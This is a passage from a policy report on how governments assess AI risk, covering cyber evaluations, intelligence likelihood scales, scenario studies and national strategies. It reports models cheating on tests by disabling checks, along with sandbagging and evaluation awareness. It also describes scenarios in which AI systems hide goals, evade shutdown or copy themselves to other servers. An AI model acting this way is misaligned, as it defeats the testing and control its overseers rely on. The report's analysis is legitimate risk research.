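| Length of cyber tasks that models can complete | Doubles about every 8 months | Doubles every 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) |
| Simulated networks | Low success on two of the first three stages | Hardest network solved in every completed run (December 2026) |
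| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4–8 months overall | 4–7 months on cyber tasks (July 2026) |

The lag in the last row is now shorter than the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks in 2025. The lag matters for risk because anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards.

The December 2026 result comes from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models found routes the institute's staff hadn't intended, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This weakens the objection that models only succeed because testers plant a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and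 that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

### From "the model can" to "the harm is likely"

For an attack to matter nationally, several things have to happen that a test of the model doesn't measure. Someone has to want to carry out the attack, get hold of the model without working safeguards, and be competent enough to use it. The target's defences then have to fail, and the damage has to spread far enough.

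Suppose two government bodies accept a test result showing that a model can take over an undefended company network in 60% of attempts. Both want to estimate how often criminals will use the model to cause a national emergency. Suppose also that each criminal group attacks once a year. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: groups that want to attack | 50 | 80 |
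| Access: chance that a group gets the model without working safeguards | 25% | 40% |
| Competence: chance that it can get into a network and direct the model | 50% | 80% |
| Test result: chance that the model could take over an undefended network | 60% | 60% |
| Defences: chance that real defences fail to stop it | 10% | 16% |
| Scale: chance that a successful attack causes an emergency | 5% | 8% |
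| **Expected emergencies per year** | **0.019** | **0.197** |

Each chance applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded, so the last row is the product of the others. Body B's estimate is 1.6 times Body A's at every step except the test. None of these five differences is large, but together they make Body B's final figure about 10.5 times Body A's (1.6⁵). If emergencies occur independently, the chance of at least one in two years is about 4% for Body A and about 32% for Body B. On the UK's risk register, Body A's figure would have a likelihood score of 3 and Body B's a score of 5.

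Better tests of the model wouldn't help the two bodies agree. If the model succeeded every time instead of 60% of the time, both estimates would rise by two-thirds and the tenfold gap would remain. To close it, they would have to compare what they know about attackers and defences. Two agencies that still disagree after reading an institute's results may therefore be working from different evidence.

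The calculation is too simple because a better model changes the other rows too. A model that works alone needs less competence from its user, and at $50 a run a group could attack hundreds of networks instead of one. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of an attack, and suggest that AI may have given them the motivation to continue as well as basic skills. More people might therefore try. An official who updates only the row for the test result would underestimate the change in risk, unless defenders benefit from the new models as much as attackers do.

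Models with similar test scores can cause very different levels of alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar scores don't show whether Anthropic is exaggerating the danger or people are underestimating the danger of GPT-5.5.

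### Errors in both directions

Tests often understate what a model can do because the testers' effort and budget are limited. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version could match the ordinary one with about 13% of the tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two simulated networks, found that performance rose with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money or patience than the institute might therefore get better results from the same model.

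For this reason, a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. The staff warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

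Artificial targets cause the opposite error, overstating what models could do in a real attack. Real companies may have people who notice an intruder and shut down the machine. An attacker also has to get into the network first, whereas models start The Last Ones with access to it. Models can also get credit for work they haven't done by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NAAIMES lists ways models cheat in tests, such as looking up the answers online or disabling a check that their work didn't pass. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the records of each attempt, but a long attempt leaves far more text than a person can read.

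Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. They could perform below their ability, which is known as sandbagging, or act more safely than in ordinary use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that frontier models are getting better at detecting tests and that some reason about how to respond. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The search covered only what models wrote, and NAAIMES notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

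Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, an institute's evidence that a model is dangerous is usually stronger than its evidence that a model is safe. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model behaves well throughout a test of its conduct, or fails at something dangerous, the result is reassuring only if the model would do the same outside the test.

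### Why institutes don't publish likelihoods

UK AISI said in 2024 that it can't translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling. Such modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, and much of the risk depends on things outside the AI system. The staff also thought the science was too young for them to certify a system as safe. The international network is similarly cautious, and its guidance for testers doesn't cover how to interpret results.

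These are good reasons for a testing body not to invent a number, but they are weaker for the government as a whole, which has intelligence agencies and already scores the likelihood of cyberattacks. An institute could also publish conditional estimates, such as how many more attacks would succeed if a given number of criminals had the model, and leave others to estimate how many criminals would have it.

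Officials have claimed more than the tests can show. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a clear picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do", and says officials will use it to inform policy. But the institute's own staff had warned that they might be underestimating the upper limit of models' abilities, so the claim about what systems cannot do is hard to defend. Test results can also prompt advice without any estimate of likelihood. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result.

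When nobody publishes a likelihood, readers tend to use the capability trend instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a warning that it "should not be read as a forecast", and AISI described its later curve for cyber tasks as "not a future prediction". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* nevertheless treated AISI's earlier trends as projections that newer models had beaten. The misreading is understandable, because AISI wrote in the same article as its disclaimer that it tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and that organisations would have to deal with the resulting risks in the coming months.

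Small changes in such a trend lead to very different forecasts. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a tight token limit, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After two years, that length would reach about two hours if it doubled every 8 months, or about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. The institute made the two doubling-time estimates only three months apart, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

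## How intelligence assessments and scenario studies state uncertainty

Intelligence analysts publish likelihoods, usually in words instead of numbers, while safety institutes avoid giving them. Government scenario writers describe the dangers of AI in much more detail but give no likelihoods. Intelligence assessments and scenario studies can therefore seem to contradict each other even when their writers hold the same beliefs.

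### How analysts reach a judgement

Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, wrote the classic essay on stating uncertainty in intelligence, *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In it, he imagined an officer reporting on photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is as close to fact as intelligence gets. It is almost certainly a military airfield, because all the aircraft on it are military. Whether its owners will lengthen the runway is harder to judge, since they may not have decided yet. Most forecasts about AI are hard for the same reason, because they depend on decisions that people may not have made.

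British analysts follow the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. In the Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) tells analysts to use all relevant sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and compare rival explanations. A judgement needs a hypothesis, a probability word and a time period, so that later events can count against it. "Hackers might use AI more" would not meet this standard because it gives no odds or date, so almost anything would confirm it.

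Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) bases the rating on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Confidence is different from probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but give a 50% chance that a foreign leader will sign a treaty with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

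Both countries' rules also require analysts to tell the officials who use their assessments about significant disagreements between agencies. A government could therefore have a dispute about AI on record without mentioning it in anything it publishes.

### Words that stand for odds

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He and a colleague drew up a table of five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%), but they couldn't persuade the agencies to adopt it. The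 United States and Britain now have scales of the kind he wanted.

| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
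| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them. An estimate of 42% is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the US one. Kent would have disliked the phrase "realistic possibility", since he wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to modify it. PHIA prefers words because exact percentages would make judgements look more precise than they are.

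The British yardstick also divides the range of probabilities differently from the national risk register. The register has three likelihood scores below 5%, where the yardstick has one term, and one score above 25%, where the yardstick has five terms. This makes sense, because emergency planners mostly deal with rare events and intelligence analysts mostly deal with what rivals will probably do. But it makes the yardstick a poor tool for catastrophes. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% and another puts it at 0.01%, both will write "remote chance", although their estimates of the expected harm differ by a factor of 400.

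### The British cyber assessment of May 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, used the yardstick in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its analysts combined classified intelligence with information from industry, academia and open sources. The table shows three of their six key judgements.

| Judgement | Term and range | What it depends on |
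|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, so that attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain (95% or more) | Attackers keep using AI to improve techniques they already have |
| The spread of AI tools will give more states and groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely (80–90%) | Skilled criminals get round models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools to others |
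| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Defences fall behind or don't change |

The judgement that attacks would become more frequent was unlikely to be wrong. The analysts were almost certain that attackers were already using AI, and they didn't say how large the increase would be, so even a tiny increase would prove them right.

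The judgement about critical systems is riskier and easier to misread, because it begins "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". It therefore gives the chance that systems become more vulnerable if defences fall behind. The overall chance is

P(vulnerable) = P(vulnerable if lag) × P(lag) + P(vulnerable if no lag) × P(no lag).

Suppose the event has a 45% chance of happening with a lag and a 10% chance without one, and the chance of a lag is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 27.5%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. Quoting the judgement without its opening words could therefore make an unlikely event seem to have a nearly even chance of happening.

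The analysts also judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027", which means a 25–35% chance that someone develops them. In the next sentence, they wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", without giving a probability. A reader could easily remember that statement and forget the 25–35% chance.

Within a year, Mythos Preview had taken over UK AISI's simulated company network without human help. That doesn't prove the analysts wrong, because the network had no defenders and events with a 30% chance do happen. They had also written that "technical surprise is likely", which means 55–75% on their own scale. The published assessment has no confidence ratings, which would have shown readers how easily a new model could change these judgements. The government's public tone changed after the Mythos test, and Jarvis's *Open Letter to Businesses on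 AI Cyber Threats* (2026) mentions the test in its warning to companies. This change fits the evidence explanation, although a warning to businesses isn't a revised estimate.

### AI in the American threat assessment

American intelligence agencies report to Congress on worldwide threats every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) concentrates on the coming year and covers AI in about a page, alongside quantum computing. Most of that page is about which country leads in AI. China is the most capable competitor and aims to overtake the United States by 2030. AI has already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars, and it could help design weapons and influence cyber operations.

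On loss of control, the analysts write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They add that AI autonomy in military and intelligence uses carries risks that engineers should reduce before wide deployment. The analysts make these recommendations to Congress without saying how likely a loss of control is, when it might happen or how much harm it could do.

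The analysts use no term from the official scale in the AI section. They write that AI "will" have a growing impact and describe what it "has the potential" to do. They use the scale freely in other sections, writing that hostile cyber groups will "almost certainly" continue their attacks and that al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members.

The sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI, even though the weapons section covers synthetic biology and genome editing. Disinformation is also missing, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes. That headline overstates the case, since the analysts treat AI as a prize at least as much as a threat.

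Some of these gaps exist because the assessment has a short horizon and because the analysts finished it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the same analysts forecast how many missiles could reach the United States in 2035, and they discuss a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has built yet. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should also consider alternatives when an unlikely event could have a high impact, and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. The profession's rules are therefore a weak explanation for why the analysts give no likelihood for loss of control. A classified assessment may include one, since the analysts offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.

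### Five futures without odds

Loss of control is much more prominent in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office's staff wrote with UK AISI and DSIT and published in June. Its five scenarios combine six uncertainties:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and in which areas it matches or exceeds people
- **Distribution and access:** how many companies and countries build the best models, and who can use them
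- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how well malicious people exploit it
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards or compete and fight

For the original 2023 scenarios, the office consulted over 70 experts and defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. For the new edition, the authors made labour displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios. They scored each outcome from 1 to 5, where a high security score means AI is safer.

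| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, similar AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading system runs critical systems while hiding its goal of resisting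 human control.

Operators also lose control of AI in Open Frontier, where rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. This happens at the lowest capability score, so loss of control in the study isn't limited to superhuman AI.

The authors warn that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The condition matters because they assume in every scenario that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against the result. Even with that assumption, the existential threat appears only as the most extreme case in the Take-Off scenario's outlook to 2040. Kent lists "could" as a synonym for "possible", the word he wanted to keep for events given no odds, and the warning uses "could" in much the same way.

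The scenario study leaves the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, on the grounds that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by "collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This isn't entirely convincing, since intelligence analysts routinely give odds for unique events with poor data. A better reason is that the scenarios overlap and the real future may mix them, so a probability for each one would have no clear meaning.

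The study still includes some statements of likelihood. The authors expect the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated, which makes Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete, less likely than it looks in the table. In an annex, they write that human-level abilities in areas such as cyber offence will "likely" arrive before robust alignment methods. They don't link the word to a probability range, so it could mean anything above 50%.

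The Cabinet Office took part in the workshops for these scenarios, and a month later it published a risk register that almost certainly has no entry for loss of control. Different teams may have been involved, but the Cabinet Office is unlikely to have left the risk out because it didn't know about the danger.

### What a reader can infer without a probability

A scenario is good evidence that its events are compatible with each other and that the experts consulted found them plausible. It also helps officials see what would follow from those events and where a policy would fail. If a policy works in all five scenarios, officials have a good reason to adopt it even though they don't know what will happen.

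The share of scenarios in which something happens doesn't indicate its probability. Operators lose control of AI in two of the five, but that doesn't make the chance 40%, because the original selection favoured variety. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a scenario more vivid without making it more likely. If a scenario had six independent outcomes, each with a one in three chance, the exact combination would have a chance of 1 in 729. Real outcomes aren't independent, but adding another still can't make the scenario more likely.

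Officials can often make a decision without a precise probability if they can judge whether it is above a threshold. Suppose a system for disconnecting AI agents from the power grid costs £100 million, would prevent £20 billion of damage in a future like the Take-Off scenario, and is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of such a future is above £100 million ÷ £20 billion = 0.5%. Two officials who put that probability at 3% and 30% can agree to buy it, because both figures are above 0.5%.

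If a scenario study gives no odds, its users have to supply them. The Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as its starting point and planned using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about which futures to prepare for, and another department could choose differently from the same scenarios.

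### The same event in three formats

Suppose planners, intelligence analysts and science advisers all believe there is a 15% chance that an AI agent will escape its operator's control and disrupt a British port within five years. They assume that people still have to approve large changes to shipping schedules, and that the chance is the same each year. They agree that one in five such incidents would close the largest ports for two weeks and cost billions of pounds.

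The planners would score the severe version, which has a likelihood of 15% × 1/5 = 3%:

> An AI agent that schedules container ships keeps running after its operator tries to shut it down. The largest ports close for two weeks. The scenario has a likelihood score of 3 (1–5% over five years) and an economic impact score of 4 (billions of pounds).

The analysts might consider any disruption in the next year, for which the chance is also about 3%:

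> There is a remote chance that an AI agent will escape its operator's control and disrupt a UK port in the next twelve months. We assume that large changes to schedules still need human approval. Our confidence is low because there are few precedents and the technology is changing quickly.

The science advisers might describe a future in which that assumption no longer holds:

> By 2030, British ports have let AI agents run their schedules without approval, because foreign rivals did so first. One agent starts diverting ships. Its operator switches it off, but copies on rented servers carry on. Within a week, supermarkets are short of food, and the ports have nobody left who can plan the traffic by hand.

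A minister who saw only the intelligence judgement might do nothing, while one who saw only the scenario might demand action that day. On the American scale, the same intelligence judgement could be worded as "almost no chance". From the register entry, a minister would learn how large an emergency to prepare for, but not that smaller incidents are four times as likely. If ports stopped requiring human approval, the "remote chance" judgement would no longer apply, and the analysts might agree with the whole scenario.

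## Which threats national strategies put first

National strategies differ considerably in which dangers of advanced AI they put first. In American AI policy, the main danger is that a rival overtakes the United States. Chinese officials and their advisers consider threats to social order, terrorism and loss of human control over AI together. African governments worry most about missing the economic gains.

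The documents differ in purpose, scope and legal force. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists tasks for federal agencies, while its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) covers threats of every kind. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance without legal force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. British priorities are spread over several publications, including the risk register and the Cabinet Office's plans for incidents with AI agents. For Africa, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) analyses the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union.

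| | Who causes the harm | Who suffers it | Route | Stated likelihood | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | China and other rivals, terrorists | The American economy, armed forces and infrastructure | Rivals take the lead or steal technology; attackers use AI for cyberattacks and weapons | Novel risks "may" come "in the near future" | Build faster, sell to allies, keep chips from rivals, test models |
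| **China** | Criminals, extremists, faulty models, AI that escapes control | The state, society, workers, humanity | Harmful content, job losses, weapons knowledge, loss of control | Five risk levels, from low to extremely serious | Standards, testing, emergency plans, shutdown mechanisms |
| **European Union** | Malicious users, models that people can't direct | The public, its rights, infrastructure | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Tiers based on what models can do | Developers assess and reduce risks before release |
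| **United Kingdom** | Criminals, hostile states, AI agents | Public services, companies | Cyberattacks, agents that evade oversight | 5–25% over two years for each new cyber scenario | Emergency planning, testing, sector regulators |
| **African governments** | People who spread disinformation, foreign platforms | Voters, workers, economies that fall behind | Disinformation, bias, privacy breaches, slow adoption | Some harms already present | Adopt AI, with rules that vary by country |

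The British percentages are the only ones in the table, and they come from the risk register, not from a strategy. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that China's five levels depend on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The register's scores measure likelihood instead. A capable system that runs hospitals across the country could get a high Chinese grade even if a disaster were very unlikely.

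### How far America fears falling behind

The Action Plan describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this with the space race. Judging by their headings, about seven of the plan's 30 policy areas, such as biosecurity and incident response, are mainly about AI failing or helping attackers. Most of the others are about building, using or selling AI.

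A rival with better models could gain a military advantage over the United States, so the plan calls for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States could also lose the market even if it has the best models. The plan argues that if American companies don't meet foreign demand, allies will turn to rivals and come to depend on them. It therefore calls for exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and software, and for encouraging American open-weight models, which it says could become global standards.

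The White House wants to sell chips to allies and keep them from adversaries. These goals can conflict, because a chip sold abroad enlarges the market for American technology but might end up with a competitor. Meeting both goals requires officials to know where the chips are, so the plan proposes exploring location checks on advanced chips.

The race also shapes how the plan treats risks from American models. America's AI Action Plan says frontier systems may pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It says American models matter partly because they are likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". CAISI's tests would then give defenders early warning. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year on cyber tasks, so testing the best American model might give defenders about that long to prepare.

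This reasoning works well for misuse by foreigners but much less well for loss of control. An American system that escapes its developer does its damage at once, and being ahead of China provides no warning. The plan does have a section on AI interpretability, control and robustness. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argued that the plan overlooks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and that this endangers both America's strategic advantage and its ability to control such systems.

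The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, partly answers this criticism. It says that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It rules out halting technological progress and proposes leading in the technology, so that a breakthrough is less likely to catch the country by surprise. Leading protects against surprises from abroad, but it also makes the first system nobody can control more likely to be American.

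The same strategy accepts that mutual restraint can sometimes serve the United States better than competition, and gives the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples. It calls for regular assessments of new technologies to show where restraint would make sense. This leaves room for an agreement with China on some uses of AI, although the strategy doesn't propose one. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) reports that the strategy's final pillar identifies China as a threat and calls for closer scrutiny of foreign investors, companies and researchers.

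Falling behind China is the main danger in the American AI documents, but only one of several in the National Security Strategy, which ranks AI against other national priorities. The Strategy calls border security "the primary element of national security" and discusses China largely as an economic competitor. It presents AI mostly as an advantage to keep, counting it among the fields that will decide future military power and including the worldwide spread of American AI technology and standards among the country's vital interests.

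### China's longer list

Framework 2.0 comes from a standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. They range from politically sensitive content and falling demand for labour to terrorists who use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Framework 2.0 also warns that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

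To prevent loss of control, China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework guards national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reported. An American official would probably assign these concerns to separate agencies. They are more closely linked in China because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control.

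Chinese emergency planners have gone further than British planners in treating AI as a source of sudden disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The UK's risk register listed AI as a chronic risk that year. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260 followed in September with guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

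The list is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster, though the conclusion may be right. The inclusion of AI incidents shows that officials want them monitored, but it doesn't show how severe officials expect them to be. The ten categories come from an existing incident classification standard and include model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, most of which would do far less harm than an earthquake.

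China's binding rules also suggest a different order of priorities. They put content first, although loss of control and weapons feature prominently in the guidance. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that the models uphold "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer consider control of political content the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far and don't expect that to change.

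A more recent ranking by researchers in Beijing also puts present harms first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It ranks catastrophic risks lower and describes the conditions that could trigger them as still poorly understood, but it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report has contributors from Chinese companies and foreign universities, and it doesn't represent any government's position.

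### Europe and Britain

The EU's Code has a much shorter list of severe risks. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, developers must pay special attention to four:

- attacks with CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour

The Code doesn't include rivalry between countries among its four risks. It is written for companies that want to sell models in Europe, so the duties fall on them. Each company has to define risk tiers by what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models might pass the highest one. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it.

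The British government has no single list of this kind. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), in early 2025 it left most AI rules to the regulators of each sector, such as finance and medicine. Critics worried about gaps between sectors, and frontier models easily fall into such gaps because anyone can use them for almost anything. Among AI-related threats, the government has published the most detailed odds for cyberattacks, and it has recently given more attention to loss of control. The British documents cover similar harms to the EU's, but their remedies are closer to China's emergency plans, since they leave much of the work to the state after something has gone wrong.

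### Development first

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, describes India and many other countries of the Global South as focusing on who has access to frontier models and on what terms. These countries see lack of access as a problem in itself. The international AI summit was called the AI Safety Summit when Britain hosted it in 2023 and the AI Impact Summit when India hosted it in 2026.

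African governments have similar priorities. Iluobe and Selvan rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 strategies they studied. They rated the emphasis on safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, medium or medium-high in six, and low in the other six. Where the strategies address safety, they mostly cover near-term harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy breaches, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Some of these harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions.

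Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural risks, which include AI that pursues the wrong goals, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and dependence on foreign technology. The gap may be smaller for dependence than they suggest, because Kenya's strategy covers "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms. The ratings also depend on which documents are assessed. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high for safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Governments can promise more in a strategy than they intend to do, and officials speaking at an investment conference might leave out risks they take seriously.

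### Shared words with different meanings

Some of these contrasts could come from vocabulary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this by measuring which words appear near "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They counted two terms as occurring together if both fell within a window of 15 words or fixed phrases. To find pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

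NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words are unrelated and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of windows, "robustness" in 2%, and both in 1%. Chance alone would put them together in 0.2%, so they meet five times as often as expected, and the score is ln 5 / −ln 0.01 ≈ 0.35.

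| Texts | Closest terms to "safety", with scores |
|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23) |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things: a product to certify in Europe, a system to optimise in America, and part of the social order in China. Talks could therefore fail even if the negotiators shared values.

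The results support a milder version of this claim. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the difference comes from translation. "Stability" scores only slightly higher than "testing" in the Chinese texts, which is weak evidence for a contrast between politics and engineering. "Health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock phrase in the EU's AI Act, so a 15-word window will always capture it. The American texts include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office, so the scores are a poor guide to current American policy.

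Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. The general word has two senses: a thing stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A broken chatbot fits the first sense, but the second requires a much more serious event. Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, a risk that would be classed as misuse in most Western documents. Someone who searched the framework for "loss of control" could therefore mistake a concern about terrorists using chatbots for evidence that China fears rogue AI.

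The word "catastrophic" causes similar trouble, even between countries that share a language. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI bills in several American states and finds that they set high thresholds for catastrophic risk, of more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. On the UK register's scale, 50 or 100 deaths would be "moderate", and "catastrophic" starts above 1,000. A Californian and a British official could agree about an incident that kills 60 people and still describe its severity very differently.

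### Disagreements that remain after translation

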